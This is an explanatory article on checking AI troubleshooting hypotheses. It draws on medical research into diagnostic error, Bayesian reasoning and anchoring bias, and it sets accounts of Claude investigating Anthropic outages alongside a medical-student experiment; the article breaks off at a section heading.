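# Checking AI troubleshooting hypotheses: lessons from research on diagnostic error in medicine

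## What diagnostic error is, and how AI troubleshooting resembles it

Diagnosis means working out the cause of a problem from its signs. Doctors diagnose illnesses, and engineers diagnose failing websites and vehicles, though they usually call it troubleshooting. Both produce a causal hypothesis, which is a proposed explanation of the illness or failure. Somebody then acts on it, as when a surgeon operates or an engineer undoes a change. If the hypothesis is wrong, the action can cause additional harm while the real cause persists.

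AI systems now do some troubleshooting. They read the records of a failing system, propose a cause, and sometimes make the repair. Software teams are fairly new to checking such proposals before anyone acts on them, but medical researchers have spent decades studying how often diagnoses go wrong, why, and which safeguards help.

### The diagnostic loop

The usual starting point is the US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), which describes diagnosis as a loop. Clinicians gather evidence by interviewing and examining the patient, ordering tests, and consulting colleagues. They interpret it and form a working diagnosis. This can be a single disease, but more often it is a differential diagnosis, a list of possible explanations that they rank and revise as evidence arrives. They then ask whether they know enough, and if they don't, they gather more evidence and repeat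 the process.

Once only one or two candidate diagnoses remain, the clinician checks whether the leading one accounts for all the signs, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether a single disease is enough to explain everything. The committee thinks this verification matters most before a risky test or treatment.

Doctors are rarely certain of a diagnosis, but they can act without certainty. The decision to treat depends on how sure the doctor is, the treatment's possible benefits and harms, and the downsides of further investigation, including delay. The action threshold is the probability above which acting on a hypothesis is expected to do more good than harm. It is low for a tear in the aorta, where delay can be fatal, and higher when unnecessary treatment is dangerous.

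The patient's response to treatment then becomes new evidence about the diagnosis. This evidence is weak, because people also recover for other reasons and the right drug doesn't work for everyone who has the disease. Doctors need follow-up too, because those who never learn how a case turned out tend to count it as a success.

How much a finding should change confidence in an explanation can be calculated. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and negative for 90 per cent of those who don't. The test will be positive for 9 of the sick patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so a patient who tests positive has only about an 8 per cent chance of having the disease. In general, a finding multiplies the odds of explanation A over explanation B by P(finding | A) / P(finding | B), the probability of the finding if A is true divided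 by its probability if B is true. When that ratio is close to 1, the finding barely helps to choose between them, however well it fits the favoured explanation. A discriminating test is an observation whose expected result differs between the competing explanations.

### How often it goes wrong

The National Academies define diagnostic error as a failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. This definition excludes a vague working diagnosis while the diagnostic process is still under way. It also excludes near misses, such as when a radiologist overlooks something on a chest X-ray but the patient's own doctor spots it. Other researchers ask instead whether someone missed an opportunity to do better, and the choice of definition affects every count of diagnostic errors.

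In the broadest US estimate, about 795,000 people a year die or are permanently disabled after a misdiagnosis, and 371,000 of them die (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023, *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*). The researchers took 15 dangerous diseases and multiplied the number of new US cases of each per year by rates of error and serious harm from earlier studies. For stroke, 952,000 cases and a 17.5 per cent error rate give about 166,000 missed or late diagnoses. Applying a 9.8 per cent rate of serious harm to all 952,000 cases gives some 94,000 people dead or disabled. Adding the remaining vascular events, infections and cancers brought the total to 603,000. Clinical studies had attributed 75.8 per cent of all serious harm to those three categories, so the researchers divided 603,000 by that share to get 795,000.

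The plausible range runs from 598,000 to just over a million. When the team counted only the principal diagnosis of each hospital stay, the estimate fell to 549,000. In *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) thought this lower figure was probably closer to the truth, because a missed secondary condition is likely to do less damage than a missed main one. They also noted that the whole calculation depends on an estimate that 30.8 per cent of diagnostic errors end in serious harm. That estimate is based on 374 harmed patients across five studies, two of which asked doctors to recall an error, which probably favours memorable disasters. The three also preferred to say that errors "contributed to" the harm rather than caused it, since some of these patients would have died anyway. Half a million is the safer figure to keep in mind.

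A patient's risk of misdiagnosis depends on the disease. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that doctors miss or are late to diagnose about 11 per cent of dangerous diseases overall, but the rate is 1.5 per cent for heart attacks and 62 per cent for spinal abscesses. Across all visits to a doctor, the chance of serious harm from a misdiagnosis is below 0.1 per cent.

*Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, a review of electronic records at a single centre, estimated that 1 in 14 general medicine inpatients experienced a harmful diagnostic error, and judged most of these errors preventable. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality suggested that emergency department doctors may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that the agency extrapolated this number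 from four small studies, all from outside the United States, so it deserves less trust.

### Why it goes wrong

The best-known breakdown of causes is by Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*. They collected 100 errors from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports, then reviewed the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Ninety cases involved injury, and 33 patients died. In seven cases nobody was at fault, a category that includes diseases with unusual symptoms. In the other 93, the team found 548 contributing factors, nearly six per case.

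System factors, such as poor communication, teamwork and procedures, contributed to 65 per cent of the cases, and cognitive factors, meaning faults in how the doctor gathered or handled information, contributed to 74 per cent. Both kinds contributed in 46 cases. The doctors mostly had the knowledge they needed but put the information together wrongly. The most common single cause was premature closure, which means accepting an explanation before examining the reasonable alternatives.

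These shares cannot show how risky any habit is, because they come only from 100 known failures. Doctors also settle early on diagnoses that turn out to be right, and the sample included none of those cases. The reviewers knew how each case ended, too, which makes a neglected alternative look more obvious than it was to the doctor at the time.

Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, describes a case of premature closure. A 44-year-old man came to hospital with headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy suggested vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels). After consulting three specialties, his doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis and gave him steroids and another drug that suppresses the immune system. He felt better. Over the next months, repeated scans showed the masses growing, but his doctors had stopped recording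 the diagnosis as provisional or thinking of it that way. Four months after his first visit, a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Steroids also relieve the swelling around a tumour, so his improvement could not confirm vasculitis, although it had seemed to.

Anchoring, an error related to premature closure, means giving too much weight to an early piece of information or a first impression. It can skew a search for the diagnosis that is still going on, whereas premature closure ends the search. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Lessons for Learning* (2026), from the Australian state of New South Wales, describes a patient who arrived with the worst headache of their life, blurred vision and a tongue that pulled to one side. The patient had never had a migraine, but staff diagnosed one and sent the patient home. Two weeks later, the patient had a seizure, and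 a scan showed bleeding from a burst artery in the brain.

Confirmation bias is seeking or favouring evidence that supports the explanation already held. Another patient in the Clinical Excellence Commission's collection had severe shoulder pain after heavy lifting, so a strained shoulder was the natural guess. The family asked for a heart tracing. Staff reported it as normal although it contained subtle abnormalities, and the patient died of a heart attack some days later. The commission files the case under missed warning signs, and nobody can know what the person reading the tracing was thinking, but confirmation bias typically leads people to read an ambiguous result as support for their explanation.

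Availability bias means judging an explanation more likely because a similar case comes easily to mind. A doctor who has seen flu all week may diagnose it in the next patient with a fever, who actually has meningitis.

All four come from mental shortcuts that usually serve doctors well, which is partly why it is so hard to measure how often the errors occur. Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, reviewed 20 studies of 6,810 physicians and rated 12 of them low in quality. In the three studies that looked at the most biases, the reported frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9 to 87.8 per cent. Experimenters can produce some of these errors by planting a misleading clue early in a case. Researchers disagree about whether warning doctors about the errors helps.

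### The same loop in software

Suppose that an online shop's payments start to fail one afternoon. A monitoring program registers that 8 per cent of them are timing out and raises an alert. The shop has an AI agent on call: a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that works in steps, calling tools and using their results. Around the model sits a harness, the program that gives it tools, instructions and memory, and checks or limits what it does. This harness lets the agent read whatever it likes but makes it ask an engineer before changing anything. What the agent reads is telemetry, the logs, measurements and request traces that a running system records. (A trace follows one request, here one payment, through all the programs that handle it.)

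The logs show payments queuing for a connection to the database. The payment program can hold at most 50 connections, and all 50 are in use. The database may have become slow, so that each payment holds its connection too long, or the new version of the payment program, which went live that morning, may be failing to release connections (a leak). A list of the open connections is a discriminating test, because a slow database would leave them busy and a leak would leave them idle. The list shows that 46 are idle. The agent proposes rolling back to the previous version, the engineer approves, and payments recover.

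A hastier agent might have restarted the payment program at the first sign of trouble. That would also have worked for a few hours, because a restart frees every connection, whatever was holding it. Like the steroids, a restart relieves the symptom under either hypothesis.

Root cause analysis, the search for the fault or faults behind a failure, would continue after the payments recovered. Suppose engineers find that the new version leaks a connection only when a bank declines a card, and that a week earlier someone had cut the number of available connections from 200 to 50 to save memory. With 200, the program's nightly restart would have cleared the leak before any customer noticed. The phrase "root cause" suggests a single cause, but this failure resulted from both the leak and the cut in connections.

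The parts of the two loops line up roughly like this:

| Medicine | Software | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Alert | 8 per cent of payments time out |
| Patient's history and records | Telemetry | Logs of payments queuing for a connection |
| Test | Query | List of open connections |
| Treatment | Rollback or other repair | Return to the previous version |
| Second opinion | Second agent | Another agent investigates the same failure |
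| Follow-up visit | Monitoring after the repair | Watching whether the timeouts come back |

### Where the comparison could break

Engineers can often run experiments on software that doctors cannot run on a patient. The shop's engineers can copy the payment program, feed it a declined card and see whether the connection comes back, as many times as they like. If the rollback turns out to be a mistake, they can reinstall the new version. In medicine, even a test may be too dangerous. The National Academies describe a 90-year-old lawyer with a new spot on the lung. A biopsy carried such a high risk of death that the radiation oncologists were comfortable treating the spot as cancer without confirming it. Troubleshooting software has limits too, because deleted data may be gone for good, some failures appear only under live traffic, and a restart wipes out evidence such as that list of idle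 connections.

A second opinion may also be less useful when it comes from a machine. Another doctor has different training and may have different blind spots, but a second agent running on the same model is a copy of the first and shares its errors. If two diagnosticians are each wrong in one case out of five and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case out of 25. If their errors coincide completely, both will be wrong in one case out of five, and their agreement adds no information. Doctors' errors are not fully independent either. The specialists in the brain tumour case, for example, all worked from the same biopsy.

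Patients often have more than one disease, so verification includes asking whether a single diagnosis is enough. Software can also have several faults at once. Engineers keep changing its parts, and two changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together, as the leak and the smaller number of connections did. An agent that blamed only the new version would be partly right, and its repair would work, but the shop would still have only 50 connections, so another leak could cause the same failure.

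## A cache failure that Claude read as a shortage of servers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses Claude to investigate its own outages. Alex Palcuie, one of the engineers who keep Claude running, discussed this in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the software conference QCon London on 17 March 2026. He now asks Claude about an outage before he opens his monitoring dashboards, although he says Claude can't fix outages by itself. In his experience, Claude gathers evidence faster than any engineer but often misjudges what caused what. His main example is a recurring failure in which the servers lose the key-value cache, a store of saved computation, and Claude looks at the graph and recommends more servers.

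### What the cache saves

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Roughly, the key determines how much the token affects later ones, and the value is the information it passes to them. Neither changes afterwards, so the server caches both in memory. Without this cache, the model would have to process all the earlier tokens again each time it wrote a new one.

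A server handles a request in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache, and during decoding it writes the answer one token at a time. Each new message in a conversation arrives with everything that came before it, but if the server still holds the cache from the previous turn, it only has to prefill the new part. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, timed prefill on a small open model. In the middle of an agent's task, with about 21,600 tokens of context, it took 0.15 seconds with the cache and 2 seconds without it.

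When servers lose their caches, the same users and conversations suddenly need far more computing. *FailSafe* (2025) deals with failures of the chips that run the model. In its experiments, recomputing a lost cache took more than 20 seconds, and the backlog delayed later requests too. Some requests wait so long that they time out and show up as errors.

Many programs automatically resend a request that has timed out, so the number of requests also rises. Zhang and Wang (2026) calculate in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* that if calls arrive at 0.6 times the rate a server can handle, and each call makes four attempts, the server receives 2.4 times the load it can handle with no new users. They also overloaded a real server for 107 seconds. When clients did not resend, service recovered within about nine minutes. When clients did resend and the server kept working on requests the clients had given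 up on, none of the calls that arrived in the next 12 minutes got an answer.

### The same wrong answer, six or seven times

Palcuie showed his audience a graph in which requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both drop together. (The published transcript labels the line "filter requests", probably a mishearing of "prefill requests". If so, the line shows the work that a lost cache creates.) Each time he asked Claude what had happened, Claude replied that request volume had increased, that this was a capacity problem, and that he needed to add servers. He corrected it six or seven times.

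Claude's answer was a reasonable first guess, because a rush of new users would produce much the same graph. Palcuie said that engineers also see two lines move together and blame the latest release. He knew to suspect the cache because he had been through this outage so often, but he expects a new colleague would believe Claude.

Adding servers might reduce errors even if a shortage of servers hadn't caused them, because the extra machines can take on some of the repeated prefill. Restarting the online shop's payment program would likewise have helped under either hypothesis. But whatever destroyed the cache could do so again.

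The two explanations can also both be true, because a surge of users can cause a cache failure that outlasts the surge. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) doubled the arrivals at a test system for ten minutes. Each task slowed down, so more tasks were open at once, and their combined context no longer fitted in the cache. The server discarded parts of it and had to recompute them, which slowed every task further. In the hour after arrivals returned to normal, the system completed only 17 tasks to an acceptable standard, compared with 138 in a run without the surge.

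A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair. Huang and Liu produced similar collapses and tried several fixes. Limiting new arrivals, a natural response to a capacity shortage, rescued one run in seven. Pausing some of the tasks already in progress, so that the rest fitted in the cache, rescued every run within minutes. Lu and colleagues found in simulations that more cache lets a system survive a heavier load, but the system can still get stuck in a collapse as long as the cache is the first resource to run out. Both teams worked with small test systems, so their figures may not carry over to Anthropic's much larger system.

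Palcuie said that a note in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude gets at the start of a session, fixed this mistake. But he expected Claude to keep confusing correlation with causation "in the other 99 situations". The number is a figure of speech, and he did not present a count of Claude's right and wrong diagnoses. Anthropic has released newer models since the talk, and they may do better.

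### New Year's Eve

Palcuie describes an incident on 31 December 2025, when few staff were working and one of the Claude models began returning server errors. He asked Claude to investigate. He had already written a file explaining the path a request takes through Anthropic's systems, and another file described the company's main data tables.

Claude looked at the last hour of errors and found a crash in the code that processes images. That code had been running for weeks without trouble, so Claude opened some of the failing requests and found that the crash occurred when a request contained exactly 22 images. It traced these requests to about 200 accounts, all of which had started sending them that night at roughly the same time. Claude then checked the sign-up times and found that the accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000, created at about nine a minute with the same email provider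 and the same pattern of addresses. The other 3,800 had been dormant since 28 December and had never sent a request. Claude told Palcuie that this was fraud and that he should stop looking at the errors.

Palcuie says he would have stopped investigating at the crash and filed a bug for another team, without calling in the account-abuse specialists on New Year's Eve.

Claude did well here because it kept asking questions whose answers could have supported or contradicted its explanation. If the crash had been only a bug, the failing requests should have come from unrelated customers who happened to attach 22 images. Instead, they came from two hundred accounts from one batch that all started at once, which is very unlikely if the crash was only a bug and quite likely if one group controlled the accounts. The bug was also real and still needed fixing.

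In the cache case, Palcuie asked Claude about a graph that fitted both explanations. He did not say whether Claude also had access to measurements of the cache. If it didn't, the evidence Claude had, rather than how it reasoned, may explain part of the difference between the two cases.

### Calculating what the evidence is worth

Bayes' rule, which gave the earlier figure of an 8 per cent chance of disease after a positive test, works for any number of competing explanations. Each explanation starts with a prior, its probability before the new evidence. Multiply each prior by a likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if that explanation is true. Then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. For an explanation H and evidence E:

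P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(E) is that sum, the overall probability of the evidence.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the situation resembles Palcuie's outage. Before seeing the graph, an engineer gives a capacity shortage a probability of 0.70, cache loss 0.20 and everything else 0.10. The graph then shows load and errors rising together. The probability of this pattern is 0.9 if the cause is a capacity shortage, 0.9 if it is cache loss and 0.3 if it is something else. Multiplying each initial probability by the matching probability of the pattern gives 0.63, 0.18 and 0.03, which add up to 0.84. The probability of a capacity shortage therefore rises to 0.63 / 0.84 = 0.75.

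The graph made a capacity shortage more likely only because it made explanations other than cache loss less likely. A shortage was 3.5 times as likely as cache loss before the graph, and it still is. Ten more graphs of load and errors would not help the engineer choose between the two.

Now the engineer checks the cache. A cache hit is a request that finds its earlier work still stored, and it turns out that hits fell before load rose. Suppose that this would happen in 5 per cent of capacity shortages with such a graph, 90 per cent of cache losses and 10 per cent of other failures. The probabilities become:

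| Explanation | At the start | After seeing load and errors rise together | After learning that cache hits fell first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity shortage | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Cache loss | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The timing is a discriminating test, because the finding is 18 times as likely under cache loss as under a capacity shortage. A fall in cache hits alone would be much weaker evidence, because a surge of users can also cause one. In nine of Huang and Liu's twelve paired comparisons, a five-minute burst of extra tasks left the system with a hit rate of about 10 per cent, while the same system without the burst stayed healthy. If hits fell in 60 per cent of capacity shortages and 95 per cent of cache losses, a capacity shortage would still be more than twice as likely as cache loss after a fall was seen.

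The starting probabilities matter as well. If the engineer had given a capacity shortage 0.90 and cache loss 0.05, the same two findings would leave both at about 0.49, and the engineer would need another test, such as counting new conversations instead of requests. A rush of users brings new conversations, whereas recomputation and repeated attempts mostly involve existing ones.

The arithmetic also suggests why a note about the cache would help so little elsewhere. The note only changes the prior for one kind of graph. Suppose it swaps the first two starting probabilities, so that cache loss gets 0.70 and a capacity shortage 0.20. The next time Anthropic runs short of servers, Claude will start by blaming the cache. If it then checks the timing and finds that cache hits did not fall first, the probability of a capacity shortage rises to about 0.66. Checking the timing can therefore correct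 a bad first guess whether Claude starts by blaming the cache or a capacity shortage.

### Getting the right measurement

Such a check is possible only if someone collects the data. According to Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026), the team that builds its coding agent has an alarm on the cache hit rate and declares an incident when the rate falls too low.

LiteLLM, which makes software that passes requests on to AI models, had a cache failure too. In July 2026, one of its updates broke caching for some customers. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) write in *Incident Report* that cache hit rates fell from about 90 per cent to between 25 and 45 per cent for customers who reported the problem, and their daily spending doubled or tripled for the same usage. Every request still succeeded, so there were no errors to investigate. LiteLLM wasn't monitoring cache use and found the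 cause only after a customer sent a detailed report, four days after the release.

Measurements can also be misleading. Zhang and Wang found that their server's counter missed between a third and half of the prompt tokens the server processed, because it counted a prompt only when the first token of the answer appeared, and many requests timed out before then. An engineer relying on the counter would have greatly underestimated how much work the server was doing.

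Doctors face the same choice of tests when two diseases look alike. Iron deficiency and thalassaemia trait, an inherited condition that affects haemoglobin, can both cause mild anaemia with unusually small red blood cells. Checking cell size again won't help much, just as another graph of load and errors wouldn't. Measuring ferritin, a protein that stores iron, is more useful because it is low in iron deficiency and usually normal in thalassaemia trait. The result affects treatment, since iron tablets correct a deficiency but do nothing for the inherited condition, and taking them unnecessarily for years can be harmful. However, inflammation raises ferritin, which can hide a deficiency, and some patients have both conditions.

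### A first responder with a file of past incidents

Claude is also regularly on call at Anthropic. For several months it has been the first to investigate failures in the automated system that builds and tests the company's software whenever engineers change the code, according to *Claude on call*, by the Anthropic engineer Sachin Malhotra. One evening a colleague told Malhotra that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a new setting that morning, and that the setting could safely be switched off. Malhotra asked the colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the rules for skipping tests were gone and the error rate was back to normal.

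In larger incidents, one agent sends others to search the logs, measurements, code changes and staff messages at the same time, then combines what they find. The median time to Claude's first analysis is 14 minutes, and in its quickest reports Claude names a cause within four minutes.

Amazon reports a similar speed for the agent that investigates failures in Kiro, its AI coding product. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a night when Kiro's answers were stalling partway through. The agent took 13 minutes and 35 seconds to narrow the cause down to a bug or a problem with adding capacity, and left an engineer to decide what to do next.

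Neither company shows how often these diagnoses are right. Malhotra says only that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time. There is also no control group, such as similar incidents that engineers investigated without Claude, so we can't tell from the 14 minutes how much time Claude saves or whether it makes fewer mistakes than engineers do. Palcuie's stories have the same limitation, and he probably picked them because they were striking. Anthropic and Amazon also sell the tools they describe. The accounts are good evidence that an agent can investigate a real failure quickly, but they give readers little basis for judging how far to trust its findings.

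Malhotra's team also keeps a file called lessons.md, where Claude records what happened in each resolved incident, the cause, the repair and anything else worth remembering. Claude reads the file before every new investigation, and if a pattern comes up often enough, the team adds it to Claude's investigation instructions. One entry is about a time Malhotra himself assumed a cause from a configuration file before checking the measurements. Its lesson, "query the data first, then theorize", applies to many more situations than a note about one kind of graph.

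The file mostly supplies prior probabilities. Malhotra says Claude's first hypothesis starts from what has happened recently, which is often sensible because faults recur. But it could also produce something like availability bias, which experimenters have induced in doctors by showing them a similar case beforehand.

A mistake in the file could also make Claude more likely to repeat it. Suppose Claude blames a cache loss on a shortage of servers, the team adds some, and the errors stop. Claude would record a capacity problem as fixed and read that entry before the next investigation. Palcuie has seen unchecked incident reports spread false explanations around a company, and he finds Claude too quick to settle on one cause when it drafts them. His team therefore tells Claude to mark anything it is unsure of as a task for a person, and doesn't treat a report as official until someone has resolved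 all of those tasks. Malhotra's colleagues can edit their instructions and the incident log, but he doesn't mention a rule requiring someone to confirm a cause before Claude relies on it.

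## Medical students misled by an early clue

When Claude is on call at Anthropic, it first reads a file of past incidents, so it begins with an idea of the likely cause. Doctors often begin with such an idea too, from a nurse's note, a patient's own theory or a similar case the week before. Experimenters can deliberately suggest a cause and see how the diagnoses change.

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tested 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates who had not yet begun their clinical training. Each student diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. Every case had three versions: one without a misleading clue, one with the clue at the start and one with the clue at the end. Each student saw four cases in each version, and saw each case only once because they would have remembered it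 the second time.

Each case filled three screens, which gave the patient's history, the physical examination and the laboratory results. Students could spend as long as they liked on each screen but knew they should work fast. The software recorded their time, and after the last screen they typed the most likely diagnosis.

### The lawyer with abdominal pain

One of the patients is a 45-year-old lawyer with persistent upper abdominal pain, which he blames on stress. The misleading clue is that he had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago and nobody has checked recently whether the cancer is active. His history also includes heavy smoking, heavy drinking and recent impotence.

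On the next screen, the student learns that the patient has spider naevi (small blood vessels that spread out under the skin like a spider's legs), a liver with an irregular surface, swollen ankles and very small testicles. His blood tests show raised liver enzymes and raised bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice. In a heavy drinker, these findings point to cirrhosis, which is severe scarring of the liver.

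The clue is true, and a doctor would be right to wonder whether the cancer had returned. A recurrence could explain some of the findings, because cancer that spreads to the liver can make its surface irregular. But a recurrence explains the spider naevi poorly.

Two experts gave "cirrhosis" 1 point, "liver abnormality" half a point and anything else 0. They also counted the wrong answers that matched the clue, which in this case meant recurrent prostate cancer. The averages over all 12 cases were:

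| | No clue | Clue at the start | Clue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Wrong answers that matched the clue | 13% | 33% | 30% |
| Seconds per word, whole case | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Seconds per word, history | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Seconds per word, examination | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Seconds per word, laboratory results | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The students found these cases hard even without a clue. A misleading clue made them much less accurate and more than twice as likely to give the incorrect diagnosis it suggested. Accuracy fell significantly whether the clue came early or late. But the difference between 0.11 and 0.17 was not significant, so we can't conclude from this experiment that an early clue reduces accuracy more than a late one.

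### What the reading times can show

Al Essa and colleagues compared two ways an early clue might lead students to an error. If the clue causes premature closure, students should spend less time on the rest of the case. If it instead competes with other explanations in their minds, they should spend more time, because they have more to weigh up.

Students read faster when the clue came first, by 0.05 seconds per word, or about eight seconds for a 150-word case. The difference was largest on the examination screen, which came after the history. There was no evidence that an early clue made students deliberate for longer, and the researchers concluded that they had measured premature closure directly for the first time. Earlier studies had inferred it from signs such as an incomplete list of the patient's problems.

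However, they acknowledge that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern. A student who suspects that the lawyer's cancer is back might settle on that diagnosis and skim the examination, which is premature closure. Or the student might search the examination for signs of cancer, count the irregular liver as one and overlook the spider naevi, which is confirmation bias. In either case, the student finishes early and gives the same wrong answer.

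The late clue also doesn't fit their explanation well. It produced almost as many matching errors as the early one, without a significant drop in reading time. Students had already read most of the case when they reached it, so they had little left to skim. But we can't be sure that the late clue left reading speed unchanged, because the average reading time for that version was exactly halfway between the other two. The researchers also compared only the averages for each version, so we can't tell whether the cases that students hurried through were the ones they got wrong.

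A fast diagnosis is not in itself a sign of error. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, timed 117 residents, who are doctors training in a specialty. The residents took 115 seconds on average to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds to reach a wrong one, probably in part because people solve easy cases both quickly and correctly. The Al Essa result is more informative because it compares the same cases, which took less time when they opened with a misleading clue.

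The instructions may have made the effect larger. The researchers asked students to imagine a busy emergency room near the end of a shift, to work as quickly as possible without losing accuracy, and to remember that "the first impression is often correct". All three versions had these instructions, so they can't explain the differences on their own. But an early clue shapes the first impression, and students who had just read that first impressions are often right had a reason to stick with theirs. Al Essa and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with less time pressure.

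The researchers also concede that experienced doctors might respond differently, although residents' accuracy fell similarly in earlier experiments. They think people are vulnerable to misleading early clues mainly when they don't know which findings distinguish a disease from similar ones.

### Telling one bias from another

By the definitions used so far, the lawyer's case could count as anchoring, premature closure or confirmation bias. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) argue that many experiments with written cases are similarly ambiguous. They were responding to a study in which doctors' diagnoses shifted after a patient suggested a serious disease. They accept the result but doubt that it shows anchoring.

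In the classic experiments on anchoring, people who have just seen a random number give estimates closer to that number, even though it is irrelevant to the question. Martínez and Martínez therefore place anchoring at the start of the process, while confirmation bias comes later and requires a hypothesis. A patient who says "I think it's cancer" provides both a first piece of information and a hypothesis, so an error that follows could come from either bias.

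They propose an experiment with five groups. Two would get a neutral cue, such as learning that this is the 47th patient of the day, two would get a cue that suggests a disease, and one would get no cue. In each pair with the same type of cue, one group would write down its hypotheses before the cue and the other afterwards. If the neutral cue changed diagnoses, that would be anchoring in the strict sense. The written hypotheses would show whether a suggestive cue had changed a doctor's mind or had given the doctor something to confirm.

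Al Essa and colleagues ran roughly half of this experiment. Their clues all suggested a disease, and they never asked students what they suspected before showing them the clue. But the full version may be hard to carry out. A random number can raise or lower a probability estimate, but it is difficult to see why being the 47th patient would make anyone think of prostate cancer rather than cirrhosis.

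Their other, more practical suggestion is to let doctors choose which tests to order. A doctor who orders only tests that could support the favoured disease, and none that could rule it out, is showing confirmation bias. The study could not detect this in the students, because everyone received the same information in a fixed order. This behaviour would be easier to check in an AI agent, since the harness can record every query the agent runs. If the online shop's agent had blamed a slow database without ever listing the open connections, an engineer could see the omission in the record without deciding which bias caused it.

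The labels are unreliable in published research too. According to Martínez and Martínez, even specialists in diagnostic error often disagree about which biases a case contains. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, reviewed 16 articles that named 28 biases. They describe premature closure partly as "anchoring to early perceptions", which makes one bias a component of another. They also use one study, of patients who needed intensive care soon after admission to an ordinary ward, as evidence for several biases. They name anchoring as its most prominent bias in one passage (for 2019) and premature closure in another, and in a third they report confirmation bias in 55.6 per cent of the 2020 cases. Counts of each bias are weak evidence of how common it is when reviewers give one error three labels.

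Martínez and Martínez think distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias matters because the remedies differ. Pausing, or listing several hypotheses before deciding, may be enough to counter anchoring. They recommend countering confirmation bias by deliberately looking for evidence that the favoured diagnosis is wrong.

### Heart failure in the nurse's note

Experiments with written cases can't show whether the same thing happens with real patients. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for it in the records of 108,019 emergency visits to 104 US hospitals and clinics for military veterans between 2011 and 2018. The patients already had heart failure and arrived short of breath.

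Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. Before the doctor sees the patient, a nurse enters a reason for the visit. The nurse mentioned heart failure in 4.1 per cent of these visits, or about 4,400, and in the rest might have written only "shortness of breath". All the patients had heart failure, and this was already in their records, so the mention gave doctors no new information.

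The researchers compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for age, the severity of the heart failure and several risk factors for clots:

| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time until that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
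| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested about a third fewer patients for a clot when the note mentioned heart failure, and the patients they did test waited 15.5 minutes longer. Yet by 30 days, about the same share of patients had had a clot whether or not the note mentioned heart failure. By Bayes' rule, the mention should hardly have changed a doctor's estimate of the chance of a clot, because it was roughly as likely for a patient with a clot as for one without. Ly and colleagues conclude that doctors may have anchored on the note and that some patients got the right diagnosis late.

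The evidence for less testing is much firmer than the evidence for late diagnosis. Before adjustment, doctors found clots during 0.05 per cent of the visits that mentioned heart failure, or only about two patients. The 30-day comparison is also imprecise. The true rate in the group with the mention could be anywhere from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, on a base of 1.1 per cent. And the researchers had to assume that a clot found later was already there during the visit.

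Other explanations are possible. A patient who tells the nurse "my heart failure is playing up" will probably tell the doctor the same thing, so the doctor may be responding to the patient rather than the note. The nurse may also know that the patient comes in with heart failure every few months. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had more severe heart failure and fewer recorded risk factors for clots. The researchers could adjust for those differences but not for signs missing from their data, such as coughing up blood. They don't know whether the delays harmed anyone, and they think anchoring probably accounts for only a small part of late diagnosis overall.

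The critics Aberegg and Graham pointed out that earlier research on anchoring had used numbers, not diagnoses. Ly and Song (2023) agreed in their reply, *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, and said that controlled experiments would be useful. The Al Essa experiment now provides some experimental evidence, but it can't distinguish anchoring from the alternative explanations either.

Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis. Software alerts could also describe symptoms. "8 per cent of payments time out" describes what went wrong in the online shop, whereas "database slow" would have given the agent a wrong hypothesis.

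### The last case as a clue

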